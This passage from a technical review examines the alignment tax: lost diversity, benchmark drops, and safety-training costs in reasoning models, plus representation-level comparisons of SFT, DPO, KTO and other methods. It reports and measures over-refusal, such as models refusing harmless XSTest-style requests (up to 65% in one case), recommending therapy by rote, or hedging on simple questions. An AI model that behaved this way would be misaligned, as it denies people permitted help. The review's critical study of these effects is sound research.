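The rows use different texts and units, so only large differences between them are informative. Still, training on data that targets only toxicity evidently can raise perplexity substantially. It is less clear whether the subject of the data causes the increase, because the experiment has no comparison run using preference pairs about a harmless subject.

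The same experiment shows that a model can become less toxic with almost none of this loss. The researchers edited Llama's activations as it ran, which reduced toxicity exactly as much as DPO had but raised the log loss only from 1.94 to 1.96, compared with 2.69 under DPO. Editing did worse than DPO on another measure, a score for word overlap with real Wikipedia sentences, which fell from 0.225 to 0.196 with editing and to 0.221 with DPO.

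### Fewer different answers

The branching factor measures how many choices a model effectively has for each token as it writes. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines it as the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a value of 3 is equivalent to a choice among three equally likely tokens. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, alignment could reduce it from 12 to 1.2.

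The branching factor also dropped when the researchers gave base models a short opening in the style of an aligned model. They infer that the low-branching paths already exist in the base model and that alignment mainly steers towards them. This fits the anchor spans but is hard to reconcile with the gap that remained after Li and colleagues' fine-tuning, which suggests a deeper change.

The narrowing also makes the models' writing less like human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares continuations of the same human-written openings. The human continuations were most similar to ordinary human text, followed by the base models' and then the aligned models'.

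SFT can do most of this damage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
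| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think model learned from the reasoning of only two other models, which may be why it lost so much diversity at SFT. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT stage and recovered some diversity when it trained on a broader mix of data. The data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method. The reinforcement learning here mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, so RL-Zero's good result may not carry over to rewards based on human preferences.

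Preference optimisation can reduce variety further. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) applied PPO, DPO and two related methods to one SFT version of the older LLaMA-7B, using a mixture of instruction and safety data. The resulting models' answers were generally more alike in meaning than the SFT model's. The experiment had no version without safety data, so it doesn't show what the safety data contributed.

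Losing some of this variety does no harm, because part of it came from wrong answers, which tend to differ from one another. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming exercises. In story writing, the number of effectively different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model rated the post-trained models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore helps readers who want one good story, but makes it harder to get many different ones from the same prompt.

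The loss is easiest to see when a model can try a problem many times. Nguyen and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 7% to 14%, but the share of problems it could solve with a very large number of attempts fell from 68% to 59%. They then trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and reversed the direction of the KL penalty to preserve the base model's solutions. This version reached 15% with one attempt and 72% with many.

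### Whether acting and predicting must conflict

Higher perplexity on ordinary text is a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. InstructGPT's loss on held-out demonstrations worsened while its human ratings improved. Sorensen and colleagues ran eight tests of general ability on models that had become worse at predicting free text. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in two. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) uses one model to score text written by other models, and the examples with the lowest perplexity are a repetitive passage and a very simple one.

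The loss matters directly when the task is prediction. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's choices in psychology experiments in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the effect of instruction tuning has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Sharper probabilities can't fully explain the decline, because the post-trained models' most likely choice also matched people's choices less well.

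Li and colleagues expect some conflict to remain however much the methods improve. A model that writes a long answer has to rely on what it will write later, and small risks add up. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of going wrong. Concentrating probability on safe phrases reduces that risk, but a good predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty of real documents. They conclude that a model of fixed size must trade off writing long answers against predicting text.

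The claim is true for a single prompt, because a model can't assign the same continuation a probability of both 60% and 80%. But a model can respond differently to different prompts, so the argument doesn't rule out a model that predicts when it sees half a news report and acts when it sees a question. Across prompts, the claim holds only if the model lacks the capacity to do both, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether theirs did.

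Sorensen and colleagues' Spectrum Tuning is a partial test. This form of SFT gives the model a task description and many varied outputs, such as different people's answers to a survey, and trains it to predict each one. On new free-text tasks, the resulting models matched their base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. On multiple-choice tasks, they had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, which is a negative tax. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, also became better at predicting choices in experiments it had not seen.

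Further training therefore doesn't have to harm prediction, and much of the usual loss must come from what developers train for. But the training in Spectrum Tuning and Centaur targets prediction and isn't meant to produce a helpful assistant. A stronger test would be to train one model for both jobs, with a marker in the prompt to indicate which to do, and compare it with two models of the same size, each trained for one job. Li and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, which is to keep both the base and aligned models and use the base model for predictions.

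## What safety training costs in task performance and helpfulness

Researchers first measured the alignment tax on ordinary language tests, such as answering questions about a passage or translating from French. The early experiments, and many later ones, trained models on general human preferences, so they can't isolate the effect of safety data on performance. Two studies come closer to measuring that effect because they add safety training to finished reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

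### The losses in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with models trained from it on a range of public tests. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
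| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Reinforcement learning with PPO lowered the model's reading score on SQuAD by a third and its translation score by more than a third, but made it much better at avoiding common falsehoods. The version that became InstructGPT also trained on pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which recovered much of the loss.

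Part of the loss probably comes from the form of the answers. SQuAD and DROP compare the model's words with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence can lose points. When the prompt included worked examples, which show the expected form, PPO's loss on DROP shrank from 14.5 points to 7.5. But the loss only shrank from 20.6 to 17.8 on SQuAD and from 14.8 to 13.4 on translation, so form doesn't explain all of it.

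Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty to 100 times its default in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but reading scores still did not fully recover, and the model earned much less reward. The scores probably did not recover because the penalty covers only answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. It has little direct effect on kinds of text that rarely appear among those prompts.

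Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of those customers' requests. Classification and question answering, which many public tests measure, made up about 18%. On customer requests, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. A model can therefore score lower on public tests and still be much more useful to its customers.

### Why Anthropic's larger models gained

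Askell and colleagues had already found that mild alignment methods did not harm large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the same company, tested full RLHF and added training for harmlessness. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked the models for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the training treated as the worse one.

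Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models did much worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their pretrained versions when the prompt had no examples, and equally well when it included examples. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had first been fine-tuned on code. They concluded that large models have almost no alignment tax.

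InstructGPT shows the opposite trend, with larger models losing more, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Under PPO without pretraining text, the SQuAD loss was 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. On DROP, the losses at the same sizes were 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5 points.

The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. InstructGPT lost most on tests where the model had to write the answer, while many of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice. TriviaQA, the one test on which Anthropic's larger models did not gain, also requires a written answer. But those models did gain on Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, and on HellaSwag, where InstructGPT's PPO version lost about four points. The training also differed, since Anthropic used no supervised stage on human demonstrations.

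Bai and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the improvement they found with model size. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones. And printing the answer choices in the prompt tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which can make the improvement look more sudden than it is.

The benchmark scores compare the finished assistant with a raw language model, so they combine the effects of helpfulness and harmlessness training. A separate experiment on preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) comes closer to isolating the effect of harmlessness data. Raising the weight of that data tenfold lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models evidently learn both objectives together more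 easily. However, the experiment measured how well models judge answers, and training an assistant with an accurate preference model doesn't guarantee that the assistant will perform well.

### Turning alignment up and down

If alignment causes a loss, more of it should usually cause a larger one. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a model whose degree of alignment can be adjusted after training. They first gave base models ordinary chat training with SFT. Then they added one extra layer and trained only that layer with DPO, on a general collection of preferences called UltraFeedback. At each token, the system computes one set of scores with the new layer and one without it, and mixes them:

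$$h_{\text{mixed}} = \lambda\, h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $h$ stands for the scores that the model converts into token probabilities. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves like the SFT model and at $\lambda = 1$ like the DPO model. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two, so if DPO doubled the odds of one token over another, $\lambda = 2$ quadruples them. This approximates dividing the KL penalty's strength, $\beta$, by $\lambda$.

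The researchers tested each setting on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on TruthfulQA:

| $\lambda$ | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

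Truthfulness rose steadily in both models. Qwen's maths score fell steadily, by almost 17 points. With the same data, Llama's maths score improved at first and dropped below its starting value only at $\lambda = 2$. On MMLU, Qwen lost 2.1 points over the whole range of $\lambda$ and Llama gained 0.2.

Qwen also got worse at conversation. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 2, a judge model's rating of its second answer in two-turn conversations fell from 7.5 to 5.6 out of 10. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a row of parking spaces, but when the user asked for the car colours from last to first, it listed popular car colours instead of those in the puzzle. Zhu, Xie and colleagues call this decline an alignment tax and attribute it to UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations. But their results suggest that the extra layer is at least partly responsible,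 because when they trained all of Qwen's weights with DPO on the same data, the second-turn rating rose from 7.0 to 7.8.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because UltraFeedback covers helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. The scoring was also automatic, so Qwen may have solved fewer maths problems or only written more answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognise.

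### Uneven losses and a false collapse

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, took more care over this ambiguity. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on questions about companies' filings with the US financial regulator. It used DPO with two changes. The loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so that long answers don't dominate, and an added SFT term keeps the preferred answer likely:

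$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(0.5\,[\,\bar m(y_w) - \bar m(y_l)\,]\big) \;-\; \frac{0.5}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $\bar m(y)$ is how much training has raised the answer's log-probability per token, and $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred answer in tokens.

The 549 training pairs had nothing to do with safety. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without the numbers and dates. In the other 171, the preferred answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and tested three tasks, with 160 questions each:

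| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | 90% interval over runs | 90% interval over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 |

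An ordinary significance test checks whether a change differs from zero. A small or noisy study can fail to detect a large drop in performance, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a skill survived. Yuan instead used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that accuracy changed by at least five points. A skill counts as preserved only if the data rule this out, meaning that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and +5 points.

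For fact extraction, the eight changes averaged −0.55 points with a standard deviation of 2.28, so the interval over runs is

$$-0.55 \;\pm\; 1.895 \times \frac{2.28}{\sqrt{8}} \;=\; -0.55 \pm 1.53$$

where 1.895 is the value from the t-distribution for eight runs. The second interval allows for the choice of questions instead of the random seed. Yuan required both to lie within the limits, and at least seven of the eight runs to change by no more than five points each.

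Extraction passed every part of the test. Tool calls narrowly failed, because the second interval reaches −5.3. Across the eight runs, the model made 45 new errors on just 17 questions, so a different set of questions might have given a noticeably different result. The failure means only that the data can't rule out a five-point loss. A smaller loss is fairly certain, since neither interval includes zero.

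The scoring rules mattered even more than the statistics. Partway through training, the model often answered "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Under a scoring program that required an exact match, extraction accuracy was 62%, a drop of about 36 points. Yuan therefore wrote a rule that treats such variants as the same answer, and finalized it before the main runs. Under that rule, accuracy at the same stage was 99%. The drop in the exact-match score could matter in practice, because software that requires "Item 1" could fail on "1". But it reflects a change of format, which a reader could easily have mistaken for lost ability.

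By either standard, the model got worse at sorting requests. At the end of training, about 11% of its answers gave a category that did not exist, such as one named after a company's quarterly revenue. Another 26% gave a valid category that was wrong for the request.

Yuan also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers. Per token, it fell by about 14% for extraction, 65% for tool calls and 77% for sorting into categories. Although the drops for tool calls and sorting were similar, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points on tool calls, compared with 30 on sorting. A correct answer can become much less probable without changing the model's output, as long as it remains the most likely answer.

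Sorting may have suffered most because it needs a single label, while most of the training pairs rewarded long answers. But extraction also needs a short answer and barely changed, and three tasks are too few to test this explanation. The study also didn't include a run without the SFT term or one with only that term, so it can't show which part of the training caused the decline. It does show that preference training, even without any safety data, can badly damage one skill while barely affecting another.

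### Reasoning models trained to refuse

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models using only safety data. The models, s1.1, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and LIMO, all came from the same Qwen chat model. Learning to reason had made them better at science and maths but also more dangerous. For instance, s1.1 gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions, compared with 16.7% for the Qwen model.

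The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. They compared two datasets:

- **DirectRefusal** pairs each harmful question with a refusal and always the same one-sentence thought: "I should not answer this question!"
- **SafeChain** contains long, varied reasoning about each harmful request before the answer.

To measure safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and used another model to judge the answers. They measured reasoning mainly with the science test GPQA:

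| Model | Safety data | GPQA before | GPQA after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 58.6 | 35.4 | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 58.6 | 51.5 | 60.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | 55.6 | 40.4 | 50.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 55.6 | 54.5 | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 49.5 | 34.8 | 29.5% | 1.2% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 49.5 | 41.4 | 29.5% | 30.5% |

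DirectRefusal made every model much safer but much worse at reasoning. The s1.1 model's score fell from 91.6 to 48.8 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 40.0 to 13.3 on the AIME 2024 competition. s1.1 then averaged 32.5 over the three tests, below the 40.8 that the Qwen model scored before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning scores less, and s1.1 still scored 87.4 on MATH500 and 30.0 on AIME, but it left the models far less safe than DirectRefusal did.

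Training s1.1 on SafeChain reduced harmful answers by about four percentage points for each GPQA point lost, compared with about 2.6 for DirectRefusal. SafeChain may therefore be the more efficient way to get a modest gain in safety. These results don't show whether SafeChain data could make the model as safe as DirectRefusal does, or how many GPQA points it would lose in the process. LIMO is an exception to the trade-off, because SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by eight points without making it safer.

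DeepSeek lost only one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled what the model already produced. This would fit the earlier evidence that unfamiliar text causes part of the tax.

A more obvious problem with DirectRefusal is that it trains a reasoning model, 5,000 times over, to think for one sentence and stop. Some of the lost maths ability may come from this habit, which harmless examples could teach just as well. Training the same models on 1,000 harmless questions with equally brief reasoning would be a good control. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning in the safety data improved the balance between safety and reasoning ability.

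Later results suggest that the losses under DirectRefusal are unusually severe. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied several safety methods to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and averaged its scores on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge. The original model averaged 65.5. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, a dataset of reasoning about harmful requests, raised the model's resistance to such requests on the StrongREJECT test from about 50% to 99% but lowered its average to 61.5. Five other existing methods gave averages between 60.0 and 63.9.

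Their own method reached an average of 64.8, almost the original score. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for recognising harmful requests and answering them safely, and adjusts the updates to protect reasoning. The researchers describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Small gains on three of the other tests made up less than half of that loss. The training also included maths and coding problems, so the scores reflect the benefit of extra practice as well as the harm from safety training.

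The loss of general performance from safety training depends heavily on the data and the method, and can be close to zero on tests of general performance. In a 14-billion-parameter model, one reinforcement-learning method raised the average score slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause, but the evidence doesn't support "inevitably".

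### Refusing harmless requests

Huang and colleagues' examples of harmful requests include a question about what the "f word" is in Spanish. The original s1.1 answered correctly, which they counted as harmful. After SafeChain training it wrongly said that no such word existed, and after DirectRefusal training it refused to answer. A language learner might well ask this innocently, so part of the safety measured by the harm score may be over-refusal.

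Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), an early collection of such requests, includes questions such as how to blow up a balloon. One of the two Llama 2 versions tested answered that question, while the other dismissed it as "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such mistakes to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words common in harmful requests instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) altered the refusals, but not reliably enough to make a model both safe and helpful.

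Ordinary benchmarks miss this loss because their questions rarely sound dangerous. A model can solve every algebra problem it could solve before and still refuse to explain how to kill weeds. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested for both kinds of loss in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using XSTest and two similar collections, OKTest and FalseReject:

| Training added | Average on maths, coding and knowledge | Safety score | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OKTest | Refused on FalseReject |
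|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 51.7 | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 61.5 | 94.3 | 30% | 24% | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning with safety rewards | 64.8 | 99.0 | 42% | 36% | 65% |

The model whose scores fell less on ordinary tests refused more harmless requests. Reinforcement learning lowered its average score by less than a point, but the model then refused 42% of the harmless requests in XSTest, 14 times as many as before. Because this compares the same model before and after safety training, it is some of the clearest evidence that safety training itself makes a model less helpful.

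SafeChain had the opposite result. Its refusal rates were 0%, 0% and 6%, but its safety score was only 59.3, little better than the original model's. It also had a weak effect on harmful answers in Huang and colleagues' experiments. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless examples to their reinforcement learning, refusals on XSTest fell from 42% to 10% and the safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.0. Refusals on FalseReject also fell, from 65% to 39%, but this result is less informative because the added examples came from the same collection as the test.

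Bai and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2022. Many of their early models gave one stock reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can score well on harmful prompts by declining in a single sentence, while being helpful takes different skills for different requests. Training therefore pushed harmlessness too far before helpfulness had caught up.

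The data collection method made the problem worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid, but the data contained no examples of excellent replies to harmful requests. Such a reply might explain the danger or try to talk the person out of the plan, as what the researchers call a "hostage negotiator" would. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

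Refusal rates on these collections don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary users, because the prompts are chosen to be confusing. If one harmless request in a hundred resembles those in XSTest, a 42% refusal rate there means the model wrongly refuses about 0.4% of all harmless requests. The share could be far higher for someone who works in medicine or computer security.

Counting refusals can also miss milder forms of unhelpfulness, such as recommending a therapist or hedging excessively. Ouyang and colleagues noticed the latter in InstructGPT. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that too many factors were involved to predict the outcome. The researchers suspect that it hedges partly because labelers were instructed to reward humility about what the model knows.

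## Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation compared by internal representations

A benchmark score shows how much a model lost in training, but seldom how the model changed internally. Two methods can produce the same score while changing activations in different layers and by different amounts. Researchers have therefore compared representations before and after alignment, and some conclude that certain methods preserve or improve them while other methods damage them. Such a conclusion can mean different things for the model, depending on what the researchers measured.

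### Four measures of a representation

Linear probes measure how easily a simple classifier can read a given kind of information from one layer's activations. High accuracy for one kind does not indicate how easily other kinds can be read from the same layer.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures similarity to the starting model. For $N$ texts, each model gets an $N \times N$ matrix $K$, whose entries are the dot products between the activations for each pair of texts. The matrix records which texts the model represents as alike. With $b$ for the base model and $s$ for the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT),

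$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b \tilde K_s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_b^2)\;\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_s^2)}}$$

where the tildes mean that the average activation has first been subtracted. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the texts in the same pattern. Rotating or enlarging the whole space leaves that pattern intact, so CKA ignores both.

Effective rank measures how many dimensions the activations really occupy. If $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of the matrix of activations and $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ is the share of the total that lies along direction $j$, then

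$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. Random noise also spreads activations over more dimensions, so a higher effective rank isn't always better.

Sparse autoencoders break each activation vector into a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as computer code or the wording of a refusal. Researchers can check which features became stronger or weaker during training. The sum only approximates the activation vector, so it always leaves out some of what the model computes.

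### Why less drift does not mean better representations

Drift is the change in a model's representations from their starting point. Training can do harm even when drift is low, because a small change can matter a great deal. Suppose an activation vector has length 10 and a component of +0.5 along the direction that determines whether the model refuses. If training flips that component to −0.5 and changes nothing else, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.995.

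A large change can also be harmless. If training rotated all the activations in one layer and adjusted the next layer to match, the cosine similarity would drop sharply, but the model would give exactly the same answers. And a model whose activations don't drift at all on harmful requests has not become any safer.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning are also the most important for the task. They fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. To find the components important for each task, they estimated how much corrupting each connection would degrade the model's output. These components were in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose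 attention patterns had changed most.

Training on one task usually did more harm to a second, dissimilar task when the two relied on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components and training only the rest preserved some of the performance the model would otherwise have lost. This is fairly direct evidence that interference causes forgetting. It also suggests that the location of a change matters more than its size, although none of these tasks involved safety.

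### What supervised fine-tuning changes

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because both include versions trained with SFT but without preference optimisation.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 for roughly the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last one. The average activation barely shifted until the last five layers, where it shifted more than twelve times as far as in most earlier layers. Effective rank varied across layers in nearly the same way in the base and SFT models. These results suggest that SFT mainly changed the geometry of the layers closest to the output.

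Zhao and colleagues conclude that forgetting happens mainly in the last layers, where new information overwrites old. Their layer-swapping experiment gives this little support. Swapping the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's layers between its base and SFT versions lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by only 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. Training only the last layers was also a poor way to teach the model something new. When they trained only the last fifth of the 1-billion-parameter model's layers, it reached 13.5% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 19% when they trained all layers.

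Whole-vector comparisons like these can miss a lot. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, on one task each. Three of the copies saw 2,000 examples. The study compared their activations with the original model's, first directly and then through a sparse autoencoder built for the original model:

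| Training data | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |

All the figures are cosine similarities, so 1 means no change of direction. The activations seem almost unchanged, while the features in the later layer changed considerably. Part of that difference may come from how the features are measured. A feature switches on only when the activation passes a threshold, so a small shift can turn it off entirely. An autoencoder built for one model also describes a retrained model less accurately.

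The refusal data changed the features about as much as the maths data did, and less than the data on sentence relations. This is one of the few comparisons of safety data with harmless data under otherwise similar training, and it gives no sign that refusals are unusually disruptive. The comparison is rough because Chopra measured each copy of the model on text from its own task.

Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most, but the counts given, 30 changed features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, don't support this. The analysis lists the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change it flags, so the counts mean only that it flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By the measure in the table, refusal training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

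### Six preference methods in three models

The broadest comparison of preference methods comes from Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with PPO, DPO and four other methods:

- SimPO trains on fixed pairs as DPO does, but without a reference model.
- ORPO adds a penalty on the odds of the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss, so it is partly imitation.
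- KTO needs no pairs, only single answers marked as desirable or undesirable.
- GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

The data came from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset also used in the experiments on adjustable alignment. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from that for the preferred one, and trained a probe to distinguish this difference from its negative. The table gives each model's probe accuracy at the best layer and its MT-Bench score, a judge model's rating of its conversations out of 10.

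| Training | SmolLM3 probe | Llama probe | Qwen probe | SmolLM3 MT-Bench | Llama MT-Bench | Qwen MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |
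| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |

Preferences became easier to read under KTO and GRPO, stayed the same under PPO and SimPO, and became harder to read under DPO and ORPO in the Llama and Qwen models. In SmolLM3, DPO and ORPO made no difference.

These changes are a poor guide to how well the models converse. KTO raised the probe's accuracy by 8 to 16 points, yet all three models scored slightly lower on MT-Bench afterwards. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy in Llama and Qwen, while their MT-Bench scores rose a little. In Qwen, the probe was about equally accurate after DPO and ORPO, but the ORPO model scored 2 points lower on MT-Bench than the DPO model. Most of the other MT-Bench differences are too small to interpret, since each score is based on only 80 turns.

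Llama's score fell in every category after ORPO training, including from 8.25 to 2.75 in maths. But Sinha and colleagues trained ORPO with a learning rate ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, and with the same number of examples per update. Large steps can wreck a model under any loss, so the result doesn't show that ORPO itself is harmful. SimPO's probe scores match the starting model's to within 0.2 points, perhaps because its low learning rate changed the model very little.

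To find out what had changed, the researchers used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. A crosscoder gives each feature one vector in the original model and another in the aligned model. If the second vector is shorter, training weakened the feature, and if it points in a different direction, training rotated it. In their reading, DPO rotated features that the two models shared, ORPO weakened them, and KTO kept them while adding useful new ones.

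There are several reasons to doubt this account:

- The crosscoders for Llama under KTO and ORPO explained only 71% and 69% of the variation in the original model's activations, below the researchers' own minimum of 75%.
- They trained each crosscoder at the layer where that method's probe did best. In Llama this was around layer 11 for PPO and layer 24 for KTO, so differences between methods are mixed up with differences between layers.
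- They attribute KTO's success to its heavier penalty for undesirable answers, but their settings gave desirable and undesirable answers equal weight.
- They attribute DPO's weaker result to its use of fixed pairs and group SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the model iteratively. SimPO used the same fixed pairs as DPO.

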